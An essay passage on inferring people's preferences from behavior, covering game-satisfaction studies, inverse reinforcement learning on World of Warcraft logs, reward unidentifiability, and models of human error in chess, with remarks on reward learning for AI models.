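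Short questionnaires also weaken correlations, because a score from three statements is noisy. Ballou and colleagues report a reliability of 0.64 for their satisfaction score, so roughly 64% of its variation reflects something the statements share. The standard correction divides the estimate by the reliability, which raises β_w from 0.04 to 0.07. Applying it to the top of the interval would put the chance of playing after a session one point better than usual at about 56% instead of 52%. The true correction could be larger, since a score that distinguishes people fairly well may be worse at detecting one person's changes from day to day.

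One extra point on the score was, however, associated with about 15% higher odds of having played in the 24 hours before the survey. People may rate a fresh session more generously than an older one. But because the score was linked to recent play, the brevity of its three statements can't fully explain why it had almost no link to the next day's play.

The best objection is that these results cover only the short term. Ballou and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they looked 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead, but they didn't test whether satisfied players stay for years or choose a similar game next time, so they limit their conclusions to the short term. As the example of the 100 players shows, satisfaction could have a large effect on whether players stay and almost no effect on whether they play tomorrow. Testing this would mean measuring satisfaction when people start a game and then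 following everyone, including those who leave.

### When more use means more value

Companies that run online services often treat use as evidence of value, and an AI developer could do the same by rewarding an assistant for longer conversations or more frequent visits. The game studies give some support to a weak version of this idea. People probably abandon many things they dislike, so whether someone still uses a product after a year may reveal something about its value to them.

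Continued play is little evidence of who is more satisfied when comparing players who have all stayed. The *League of Legends* players who play out of guilt would look just as well served as those who play for fun. A game's design can also make people want to play without liking it, in which case more hours would be a warning sign.

None of these studies raised satisfaction experimentally, so they can't show what would happen if a developer made a better product. A better assistant might well attract more use. But a developer who uses hours as a reward is inferring value from use, which works only if use reliably rises with value. Someone who spends twice as long with an assistant this week may have found it twice as useful, or may have needed six attempts to get one letter right.

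## Inferring a reward function from player logs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward from behavior, whereas a developer who rewards an assistant for hours of use has chosen the reward in advance. If IRL works, the reward it infers should predict how players will respond to changes in the game better than a cloned policy does.

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, used IRL to estimate what players of *World of Warcraft* want.

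### From movements to motives

The data came from a public log of a Taiwanese server, which recorded the movements of over 70,000 players every ten minutes for three years. A player's state, the situation in which they choose, includes their level, race, class, guild and the length of the current session. The action is to stay in the current zone or move to another. Players have between a few and more than a hundred zones to choose from, depending on their level.

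The reward has five components. The researchers chose them by hand from Yee's ten motives and wrote a formula for each:

| Motive | What earns the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Leveling up faster than the average player | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to Battlegrounds and Arenas, where players fight each other | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
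| Teamwork | Recent visits to dungeons, raids, Battlegrounds, Arenas or zones held by the Alliance faction | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Long sessions and many days of play in a row | 0.12 |

These formulas are rough. A trip to an Arena counts as both competition and teamwork, and the escapism formula gives the same score to someone who plays to forget about work and someone who simply loves the game.

The algorithm begins by valuing every move for each motive separately. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward for motive i that a player can expect after taking action a in state s, if they care about nothing else from then on. A neural network learns these values by repeatedly moving its estimate toward:

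f_i + γ · max Q_i(s′, b)

Here f_i is the reward for motive i that the player has just earned, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the moves b available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The log supplies the states, moves and rewards, so the method needs no simulator or model of the game's dynamics, which is an advantage for a game as complicated as *World of Warcraft*. But the network has to extrapolate for moves that players rarely made.

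The next step is to find weights φ_i, all at least zero and adding up to 1, that make the players' actual moves look as good as possible:

Σ φ_i Q_i(s, a) ≥ Σ φ_i Q_i(s, b) − ξ

This must hold for every alternative b. The number ξ is how far the player's move a falls short of the best alternative, and the algorithm finds the weights that minimize the total shortfall.

Suppose a player can go to a quest area, worth 5 for advancement and 1 for teamwork, or to a dungeon, worth 2 for advancement and 4 for teamwork. If the weight on advancement is w and the weight on teamwork is 1 − w, the quest area is worth 1 + 4w and the dungeon 4 − 2w. A player who picks the dungeon therefore has a w of at most 0.5. Suppose the player can also go to a city, worth 1 for advancement and nothing for teamwork. No weights make the city the best choice, so the algorithm treats a visit there as a mistake. The player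 may have gone to chat with friends, but socializing isn't one of the five motives.

*Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2019) revises the method to be vector-valued, which means that it keeps the five values as a list instead of assuming from the start that players add them up. A move is acceptable unless some alternative is better for every motive. The quest area and the dungeon both pass this test, and the city fails. The paper uses a theorem that a policy passes exactly when some set of weights makes it optimal. This assumes little about a single player, who can have any weights, but more about a large group, because the algorithm still looks for one set of weights that fits everyone in it.

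### How far to trust the weights

Wang and colleagues interpret the weights as shares of motivation, so that advancement makes up 40% of what drives the average player. But these shares depend on the units used to count each activity. If they had counted Arena and Battleground visits in tens, competition would need ten times the weight to explain the same choices. Once the weights were rescaled to add up to 1, competition's share would rise from 10% to 53%, even though the players' behavior was the same.

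Comparisons between groups are safer because the units stay the same. Players below level 50 put more weight on advancement than those at higher levels. Warriors valued advancement more, and priests, whose spells mostly help teammates, valued relationships more. Guild members put more weight on teamwork and relationships than other players, but the relationship reward is time spent in a guild, so this result is partly built into the definition.

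The researchers checked these patterns against what they call common knowledge about the game and against two earlier studies of its players. They didn't ask any players about their motives, though Yee's questionnaire, the source of the five motives, would have been an obvious check.

The weights contain some information that helps predict players' moves. In the 2018 version, the model predicted a player's next move correctly 56.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 52.5% with random noise added to the weights and to 45.9% when the model counted only advancement. Replacing the neural network with a linear model reduced accuracy much more, to 29.5%. A classifier that copied players' moves reached 31%, but it was also much simpler than the network.

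The 2019 version reports an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 49% to 59% for three other IRL methods and 75% for a simpler way of estimating the value of moves. This test was easier, because a prediction counted as correct if the player made the move at any time in the next five steps. Neither version reports the accuracy of always predicting that players stay where they are. The 2019 version reports an "inverse learning error" of 11% to 13%, compared with about 20% for the other methods. But Wang and colleagues calculated this error by treating each model's own weights as correct, so it can't show which method's weights are closer to the players' motives.

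In November 2008 an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the inferred weights on advancement and competition rose sharply. Wang and colleagues take this as a change in motivation, but players already at level 70 had been unable to level up, so they may have wanted to advance just as much before. Using the weights inferred before the expansion to predict where players went after it would have been a stronger test of whether the weights describe lasting tastes, but the researchers fitted new weights instead.

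They acknowledge a deeper problem. Some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without leveling up quickly, and the 2018 model can't distinguish players who enjoy the quests from players who don't know a faster way. In the 2019 version, they say that a weaker assumption largely eases this problem, and they cite the smaller learning error as evidence. But that error has no bearing on the problem, for the reason given above.

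### Agents with goals and agents that copy

Another approach is to write down a goal, train an agent to pursue it, and see whether people play like the agent. *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling* (Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, 2014) did this with *MiniDungeons*, a small turn-based game with monsters, potions and treasure. In the study, 38 players each completed ten levels, producing 380 records of play.

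The researchers designed five personas, agents with explicit utilities. Every persona earns 0.5 for reaching the exit and loses 0.01 for each move, except the Runner, which loses 0.02 per move. The Treasure Collector also earns 1 for each treasure and the Monster Killer 1 for each monster, while the Survivalist loses 1 for dying. The Exit persona has no other goal. The researchers also built clones, which have no utilities. They trained each clone to make the same moves as one player on nine levels, then tested it on the tenth. Personas and clones used the same type of small neural network, so they differed only in their training objective.

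A follow-up, *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making* (Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, 2016), compared the agents with people in three ways. It checked whether an agent in the player's position would make the same next move, whether the agent would go for the same next monster, potion, treasure or exit, and whether the agent would finish the level with similar totals, such as treasures collected and moves made. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

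| Agent | Next move | Next target | Level totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching persona | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Clone trained on moves | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Clone trained on targets | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Clone trained on totals | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Clones were slightly better at matching individual decisions, and personas were better at matching totals. It's impressive that five personas with hand-written goals came so close to clones trained on each player's own play. However, the researchers picked the best persona after seeing how the player had played the level, while they tested each clone on a level it hadn't been trained on. This advantage matters most for totals, the only comparison the personas won. The Treasure Collector was the best match for 326 of the 380 records by moves but only 221 by totals, so the personas' score on totals depends more on choosing the right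 persona for each record.

The best-matching persona also changed with the level. Judged by totals, the Treasure Collector was the best match for 34 of the 38 players on level 10, but for only seven of the same players on level 7, where 18 matched the Monster Killer. The layout of the levels is a more likely explanation than a change in so many players' preferences. *Playtesting* (2021) also notes that different personas play in much the same way on some layouts. If the only route to the exit passes a monster and a treasure, the Runner's play will resemble the Treasure Collector's.

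In *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games*, an earlier paper on personas, Holmgård and colleagues argued that such agents could serve as "psychometrically valid" simulations of how players make decisions. Agreement with players' moves isn't enough to establish this validity, but it does make personas useful to a designer who wants to know what a treasure hunter would do in a new level before anyone plays it.

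### Gold, rocks and a hidden ambiguity

*Can we infer player behavior tendencies from a player's decision-making data?* (Shergadwala, Teng and Seif El-Nasr, 2021) estimates the weights that individual players give to different features of a game, whereas a persona's utilities are fixed in advance. In *BoomTown*, a mining game developed by Gallup, players dig through rock to collect gold. The paper models how a player decides whether to move on and in which direction, assuming that players know the rules perfectly, don't plan ahead, and choose with some randomness.

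They then simulated 5,000 decisions by each of two artificial players, one who hardly minded rock (a weight of 0.3) and one who avoided it (0.8). The method estimated the weights accurately, at 0.28 and 0.78. But the same model had generated the data, so this was an easier test than the one Lu and colleagues ran with their scripted bots. Shergadwala and colleagues say they have not yet tested the model on people.

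The model did worse on thresholds, which represent how much gold or rock has to be nearby before it affects the player. For the player who avoided rock, the true thresholds were 50 for gold and 20 for rock, and the estimates were 65 and 38. The formula explains why. The decision to move on depends on:

w₁(G − δ₁) − w₂(R − δ₂) = w₁G − w₂R − (w₁δ₁ − w₂δ₂)

G and R are the amounts of gold and rock nearby, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the thresholds. The thresholds affect behavior only through the last bracket. The estimates give that bracket a value of 30.9, close to the true value of 31.5. But raising both thresholds in the right proportion leaves every decision unchanged, so observing more decisions couldn't determine each threshold separately.

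### Many rewards for the same behavior

Reward functions have the same problem. In the dungeon example, any weight w on advancement from 0 to 0.5 explains the player's choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the reward that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The dungeon's lead over the quest area is 3 − 6w, which is greatest when w is 0, so applying this rule to the one choice implies that the player doesn't care about advancement at all. More choices would narrow the range, but the weight picked within it would still depend on the rule rather than the data.

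Some ambiguities remain however much the player does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes a change to the reward called potential shaping:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′, and Φ, the potential, can assign any number to each state. Suppose a player can reach a treasure with a reward of 5 either through an armory or across an unpleasant bridge with a reward of −1. Let γ = 1, and let the potential be 10 in the armory and 0 everywhere else.

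| Step | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to armory | 0 | 10 |
| Armory to treasure | 5 | −5 |
| **Total through the armory** | **5** | **5** |
| Gate to bridge | −1 | −1 |
| Bridge to treasure | 5 | 5 |
| **Total across the bridge** | **4** | **4** |

The armory is better by 1 under both rewards. But a researcher who recovered the original reward would report that the player wants treasure, while one who recovered the reshaped reward would report that the player loves entering armories and hates taking treasure from them.

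The trick works in general because the player gains the potential of each state on arriving and loses it on leaving. Along any path, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a given state therefore change by the same amount. Since the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between action values, the probabilities of the player's noisy choices stay the same too.

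Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best behavior whatever the rules of the environment. In a single game, other changes may also be impossible to detect from behavior. For example, we can't learn from a player's actions how much they would like a room they can't reach.

The five fixed components in the *World of Warcraft* model rule out most of this reshaping, since none of them pairs a reward for entering a place with a penalty for leaving it. This restriction makes the weights easier to interpret, but it comes from the researchers' theory of motivation.

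### Two players on the right-hand path

So far, the player has been good at getting what they want. The problem becomes much worse when the observer doesn't know that.

In a hypothetical game, players choose between a left path and a right path. Ella prefers the right path and is a skilled player, so she takes it. Finn prefers the left path, but he is a perverse planner who always picks the option that is worst for him, so he also takes the right path.

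| | Value of left | Value of right | Planning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 0 | 1 | Picks the best | Right |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | Picks the worst | Right |

Adding noise to the model doesn't distinguish Ella from Finn. In the Boltzmann formula, the chance of going right depends on β times the value of right minus the value of left. For Ella, that difference is 1 and β is 2, so the product is 2. For Finn, the difference is −1 and β is −2, so the product is also 2, and both players go right 88% of the time. If the designer adds a third path or a hundred new levels, Finn's reversed values and reversed planning will still cancel out, and he will play exactly like Ella.

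The difference matters when someone tries to help the players. If a designer closed the left path to save them time, Ella wouldn't be harmed, but Finn would lose the path he likes.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. An AI system that has a person's exact policy, but no information about their planner, therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the system does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the maximum possible regret.

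Preferring simpler hypotheses does little to rule out Finn, even though he seems ridiculous and Ella seems simple. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning Ella into Finn takes only two minus signs, so his program is hardly longer than hers. Some absurd explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, are simpler than any sensible one. A sensible account of a real person has to specify biases, including how strong each one is and when it appears, which takes a long program.

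They acknowledge that they argue for this last step but do not prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the right answer could be the shortest program. Still, their conclusion is convincing. People recognize one another's mistakes by relying on assumptions about what people usually want and how they usually fail.

Nobody plans like Finn, but ordinary differences in belief cause the same problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in either case given what she believes.

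### Changing the game, assuming more or needing less

One remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal whether the agent values y. If it chooses y over x in another maze when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, that choice can show how much it values y.

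Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can redesign the environment freely needs few experiments to infer a player's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If a player is indifferent between a gem for certain and a 70% chance of a crown, with nothing otherwise, the gem is worth 0.7 on a scale where the crown is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. One experiment can test many states at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to find the reward of each of 100 states to within 0.01.

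They also simulated more realistic experiments, in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of the many methods that used a single maze typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Game designers can run such experiments more easily than almost anyone else, since they already build levels. Changing the game also tests whether an inferred reward is useful, because a reward that fits only the old level is little better than a model that copies the player's behavior. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly notes that most earlier work focused on reproducing behavior in the environments where it was observed, rather than on new tasks.

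Testing players in new environments has limits, though. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state a player reaches. If it can also depend on where the player came from, as in the armory, no experiment can rule out potential shaping. They also assume that the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, we can't tell Ella from Finn with any set of mazes.

Separating those two requires an assumption about planning. Requiring β to be positive, so that people are more likely to choose what they like, is enough to rule out Finn. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake, and they hope that a few modest ones will make it possible to infer the rest from data. Asking the player helps in practice, but an answer is also behavior, and believing it means assuming that people usually mean what they say. A wrong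 assumption about planning can be worse than none if it makes the learner confident in the wrong goal, so it's useful to measure how people err in games with a known goal.

Some purposes don't require finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave an algorithm that may never find an expert's reward function but produces an agent that performs almost as well as the expert, as judged by that function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If an expert collects eight coins and fights two monsters per level on average, an agent with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever coins and monsters are worth to the expert.

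*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) turns this idea into a general method. It works out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data the same, and which wouldn't affect each use of the reward. Potential shaping is harmless if the reward is only used to train an agent that plays well, for example to test levels, but it may make the reward useless for researchers who want to infer players' motives from it, as Wang and colleagues did.

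A good-enough reward also reproduces the person's mistakes. An agent that matches Finn's play will take the right-hand path as reliably as he does. AI developers usually want assistants that can do better than the people they learn from.

Suppose a travel assistant tries to learn what someone wants from their bookings, and this person always books 40-minute connections and often misses them. They may care enough about short trips to accept the risk, or they may keep underestimating delays. Both explanations fit every past booking and would predict the next one equally well. But the assistant should book another tight connection if the first is right, and allow an extra hour at the airport if the second is. It can't determine which is right from more bookings made in the same way.

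## How players err when the goal is known

Researchers can use rated chess to check whether people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, because most players want to win. A few have other aims, such as protecting a rating they have just reached.

Two tools can be used to judge a chess move. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, estimate the value of a position in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. When only a few pieces remain, endgame tables give the exact result with perfect play by both sides.

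### One pawn, three readings

Suppose players choose between two moves, one of which is better by one pawn. In easy positions they miss the better move 5% of the time. The odds of choosing it are 19 to 1, so the Boltzmann formula gives β = ln 19, or 2.94 per pawn. A learner then uses this β to infer how much the same players value a pawn in other positions.

| Position | Players who find the better move | β × difference in value | Inferred value of the pawn |
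|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | ln(95/5) = 2.94 | 1 pawn |
| Hard | 60% | ln(60/40) = 0.41 | 0.14 pawns |
| Contains a trap | 40% | ln(40/60) = −0.41 | −0.14 pawns |

The players want the pawn equally in all three positions, but the learner infers that they hardly care about it in the hard position and would rather lose it in the one with the trap. More games would make these estimates more precise but not correct them. How wrong the estimates are in practice depends on how much error rates vary for reasons other than the value of the moves.

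### Difficulty, skill and time

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compares the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position as possible sources of mistakes. It uses positions with at most six pieces, for which endgame tables give the exact result. About 24.6 million came from amateur games online and 880,000 from games between top tournament players. A move counts as a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

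The simplest measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that were blunders. On a set of amateur positions in which half the players had blundered, this share alone predicted with 73% accuracy whether a player had blundered, and adding other measures of difficulty raised the accuracy to 75%. Predictions from players' ratings were 55% accurate and those from the time left were 53% accurate, and neither factor improved the prediction once difficulty was included. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of blunders affected error rates more than a 600-point difference in rating did, although a player scores about 97% against an opponent rated 600 points lower.

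Difficulty predicted blunders better than skill did, partly because it varied so much from one position to the next. Skill clearly matters too. When the researchers took 25 common positions one at a time, players' ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

The Boltzmann model gets part of this right. Suppose every safe move has the same value and every blunder costs the same. The formula then makes each safe move c times as likely as each blunder, where c = exp(β × cost of a blunder). With g safe moves and b blunders, the chance of a blunder is:

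b / (c·g + b)

Anderson and colleagues found that this curve roughly matched the data with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. For a position with ten legal moves, it gives these blunder rates:

| Blunders among the ten moves | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

So a large part of what makes a position difficult is simply the number of ways to go wrong, which the formula handles well.

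However, positions with the same numbers of safe moves and blunders can have different blunder rates, which these assumptions don't allow. Among such positions, the researchers could still predict blunders with about 70% accuracy by looking one move further ahead. When only one move was safe, players blundered more often if their opponent would find the mistake hard to punish. Some of this may reflect differences in how much the blunders hurt the player's chances, but a mistake that is hard to punish is probably also hard to see.

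A few common positions contradict the formula more directly. If skill means a higher β, stronger players should blunder less in every position, but in these they blundered more. The players had a forced win and risked nothing worse than a draw, so they had no reason to give up the win on purpose.

### What a pawn is worth when you are winning

In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) studied about 700,000 moves from 208 tournaments. They measured each error as the difference between an engine's score for its preferred move and its score for the move played. The average error was smallest in level positions and grew almost in proportion to the size of the advantage, whichever side had it.

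One explanation is that people perceive value in relative terms. Losing one pawn feels serious when the game is level but minor when you are five pawns ahead, much as a $10 saving seems larger on a $20 book than on a $2,000 sofa. Another, which Regan and colleagues take from a student paper by Stedile, is that players sensibly take fewer risks when the game is close. Regan and colleagues fitted a curve to the average score that players went on to achieve from positions with an engine score of v pawns:

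score = 0.98 / (1 + 1.03·exp(−0.78v))

According to this curve, dropping from 0 to −1 lowers a player's expected score from 48% to 30%, while dropping from +5 to +4 lowers it only from 96% to 94%. A player who cares about results should therefore worry much less about losing a pawn when far ahead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests computer-written chess commentary, converts engine scores into chances of winning for the same reason. A learner that measures reward in pawns would wrongly infer that players value pawns less when they are ahead.

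To separate the two explanations, Regan and colleagues looked at games between players at least 150 rating points apart. A player that much stronger can be about a pawn behind and still expect an even result. If players adjusted their risks to the expected result, the evaluation at which they made the smallest errors should also have shifted by about a pawn. It stayed at zero, which favors relative perception.

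I would not rely heavily on that test alone, because the engines may contribute to the pattern. *Daniel Kahneman 1934 2024* (2024), a blog post that revisits the finding, shows the pattern for both amateurs and grandmasters but notes that engine scores vary more in lopsided positions. In the 2014 study, games between computers also showed the pattern, though much more weakly. Either way, β per pawn isn't constant, even for one player in one game.

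Engine scores can also be a poor measure of what a move is worth to a person, because they are calculated on the assumption of excellent play afterwards. In positions with the same score, human players did 2% to 3% worse when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's, presumably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Games between computers showed no such difference. Teams of people using chess programs also steered games toward positions with fewer reasonable moves than the programs reached on their own. A player who expects to make mistakes may have good reason to simplify the game, but a learner that relies on engine scores would count that choice as an error.

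### Mistakes that a model can predict

If mistakes were only random noise around the best move, a weakened engine might imitate weak players fairly well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested this idea in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using games from the website Lichess. They limited how many moves ahead Stockfish, a leading engine, could search, and also used early and late versions of Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself.

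Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela did so at most 46% of the time. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including much weaker ones, so weakening Stockfish didn't make it play more like a weak player. This shows that an engine can play at a person's level without making that person's mistakes, but it isn't a direct test of the formula, because neither method of weakening adds Boltzmann noise.

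The researchers then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games in one rating band and was most accurate for players near that band. The highest accuracy was 52.9%. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia was better than Leela at predicting large blunders, so people's mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

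Later models have improved steadily. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several of them on 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2, one network for all ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie, which reads the whole game so far | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model could predict every move correctly, because players of equal strength choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them play one move and 40% another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Stronger players are more predictable, as the Boltzmann model would suggest. In *Matilda* (2026), Maia-3's accuracy on a different set of games rose from 52% for players rated 900 to 1200 to 61% for those rated 2500 to 2800.

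Part of the improvement comes from information that has little to do with the value of the moves. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted much better when it received the previous seven positions along with the current one. Apart from a few special rules, how a position arose doesn't affect which move is best. But it gives some evidence of the player's plan, and a player who has misjudged an attack will probably go on misjudging it. The Boltzmann formula treats each choice as independent, so five moves in a mistaken attack would count as five separate pieces of evidence about what the player wants.

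### The clock changes the noise

Maia-3's training data leave out moves made after either player's clock falls below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) included those moves. Players lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move compared with the engine's choice when they had more than half of their time left, and 1.36 when they had less than 5% left.

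Positions late in a game may simply be harder, so Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models, only one of which could see the clocks. They then tested both on positions in which the players had less than 5% of their time left:

| Who is moving | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Model told that there is plenty of time | 9.0% |

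Both of the first model's rows use the same boards, so the clock accounts for the difference between 11.4% and 9.0%. The model learned this from ordinary games, where players who run short of time may also differ in other ways, such as being tired or distracted. Randomly assigning time limits in an experiment would show how much the clock itself matters.

The model without clock information played too weakly when there was plenty of time and too strongly when there was little. A learner with a single β makes the same mistake, underestimating how much players want to win when they are rushed and overestimating it when they aren't.

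These results fit the weak effect of time in the earlier study by Anderson and colleagues. In their three-minute games, the blunder rate barely changed until about ten seconds remained. Most moves come before that point, so the time remaining does little to predict blunders on a typical move, though it helps a lot in the last seconds.

### Which errors a learner can survive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which departures from the Boltzmann formula are harmless. It assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the wrong model of how people choose.

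If the aim is only to learn which behavior is best, the learner succeeds as long as the person takes the best available action more often than any worse one in every situation. The exact probabilities don't matter. In the opening example, the learner badly underestimates the pawn's value in the hard position but still identifies the better move. It fails in the position with the trap, where most players choose the worse move.

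The assumption that the best move is the most popular one fails for weak players in many positions, at least according to models of human play. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's predicted move is a blunder at its lowest skill setting and the engine's best move at higher settings. The paper selected positions for this property, so the number doesn't show how common they are in ordinary games.

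Ranking all possible behaviors correctly requires much more than finding the best one. The learner can be wrong only about the value of β, and the true β must be the same in every situation. Suppose a coach can help a player gain one pawn in hard positions or 0.2 pawns in easy ones. A learner using β = 2.94 everywhere values the one-pawn gain at only 0.14 pawns, so it recommends helping in easy positions instead.

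Skalse and Abate also found that a learner that assumes perfect play isn't robust to any departure from it, so the Boltzmann model is at least an improvement. But a learner using the Boltzmann model generally needs the right discount factor for later rewards. Suppose a player takes one coin now over two coins five steps later, because each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 20%. The later coins are worth 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66 now. A learner that assumes a cut of 5% per step would value them at 1.55, and could explain the choice only by inferring that the player doesn't much like those two coins.

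### Small errors and large ones

These theorems are about whether the inferred reward is exactly right in some respect. In practice, a slightly wrong reward might be good enough, if small errors in the model of a person led only to small errors in the reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who almost matches the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person has odd habits at exactly the observed settings, such as a tendency to press the pedal 61.37% of the way down. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and I agree.

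Their positive result gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × D

D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. k measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from similar ones. If the limit holds, halving D halves the largest possible average error, so it is worth improving models of people. The limit requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but most of the biases they simulated behaved as the limit predicts.

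They also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect flying inferred the wrong location. The error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the real human behavior into the assumed model. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers already had a model of how people flew.

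Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object that the earlier limit assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. They also count two rewards as close if it would be safe to pursue one instead of the other, whereas Hong and colleagues compare the rewards' numerical values.

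For example, suppose one person values the left path at 0.01 more than the right, and another values it at 0.01 less. With β = 1, the first goes left 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so a tiny error in the model of choice is enough to mistake one person for the other. Their rewards are almost the same by the first measure but opposite by the second.

People choose almost at random when they are nearly indifferent, but also when a decision is too hard for them. If both people are nearly indifferent, mistaking one for the other does little harm, and the optimistic view is right. In a difficult chess position, however, players may split almost evenly between two moves even though one of them wins the game. Since behavior alone doesn't reveal whether someone is indifferent or confused, I think the pessimists have the better argument wherever decisions are hard. *Partial Identifiability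 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard models of choice, including the Boltzmann model, meets the conditions for being robust to small changes in the observed behavior.

### Mistakes as evidence

People's mistakes can also make their preferences easier to infer, if the learner knows what kind of mistakes they make. A perfect player who always takes a gem over a coin reveals that the gem is worth more, but not how much more. If a player known to have β = 1 takes the gem 88% of the time, the gem must be worth about 2 more than the coin, because ln(88/12) is about 2.

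Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Wrongly assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is too far away to see. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

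The learner still has to find out which biases people have. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Shah and others tried to learn these biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. That fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a learner can't separate a person's goals from their planning using behavior alone.

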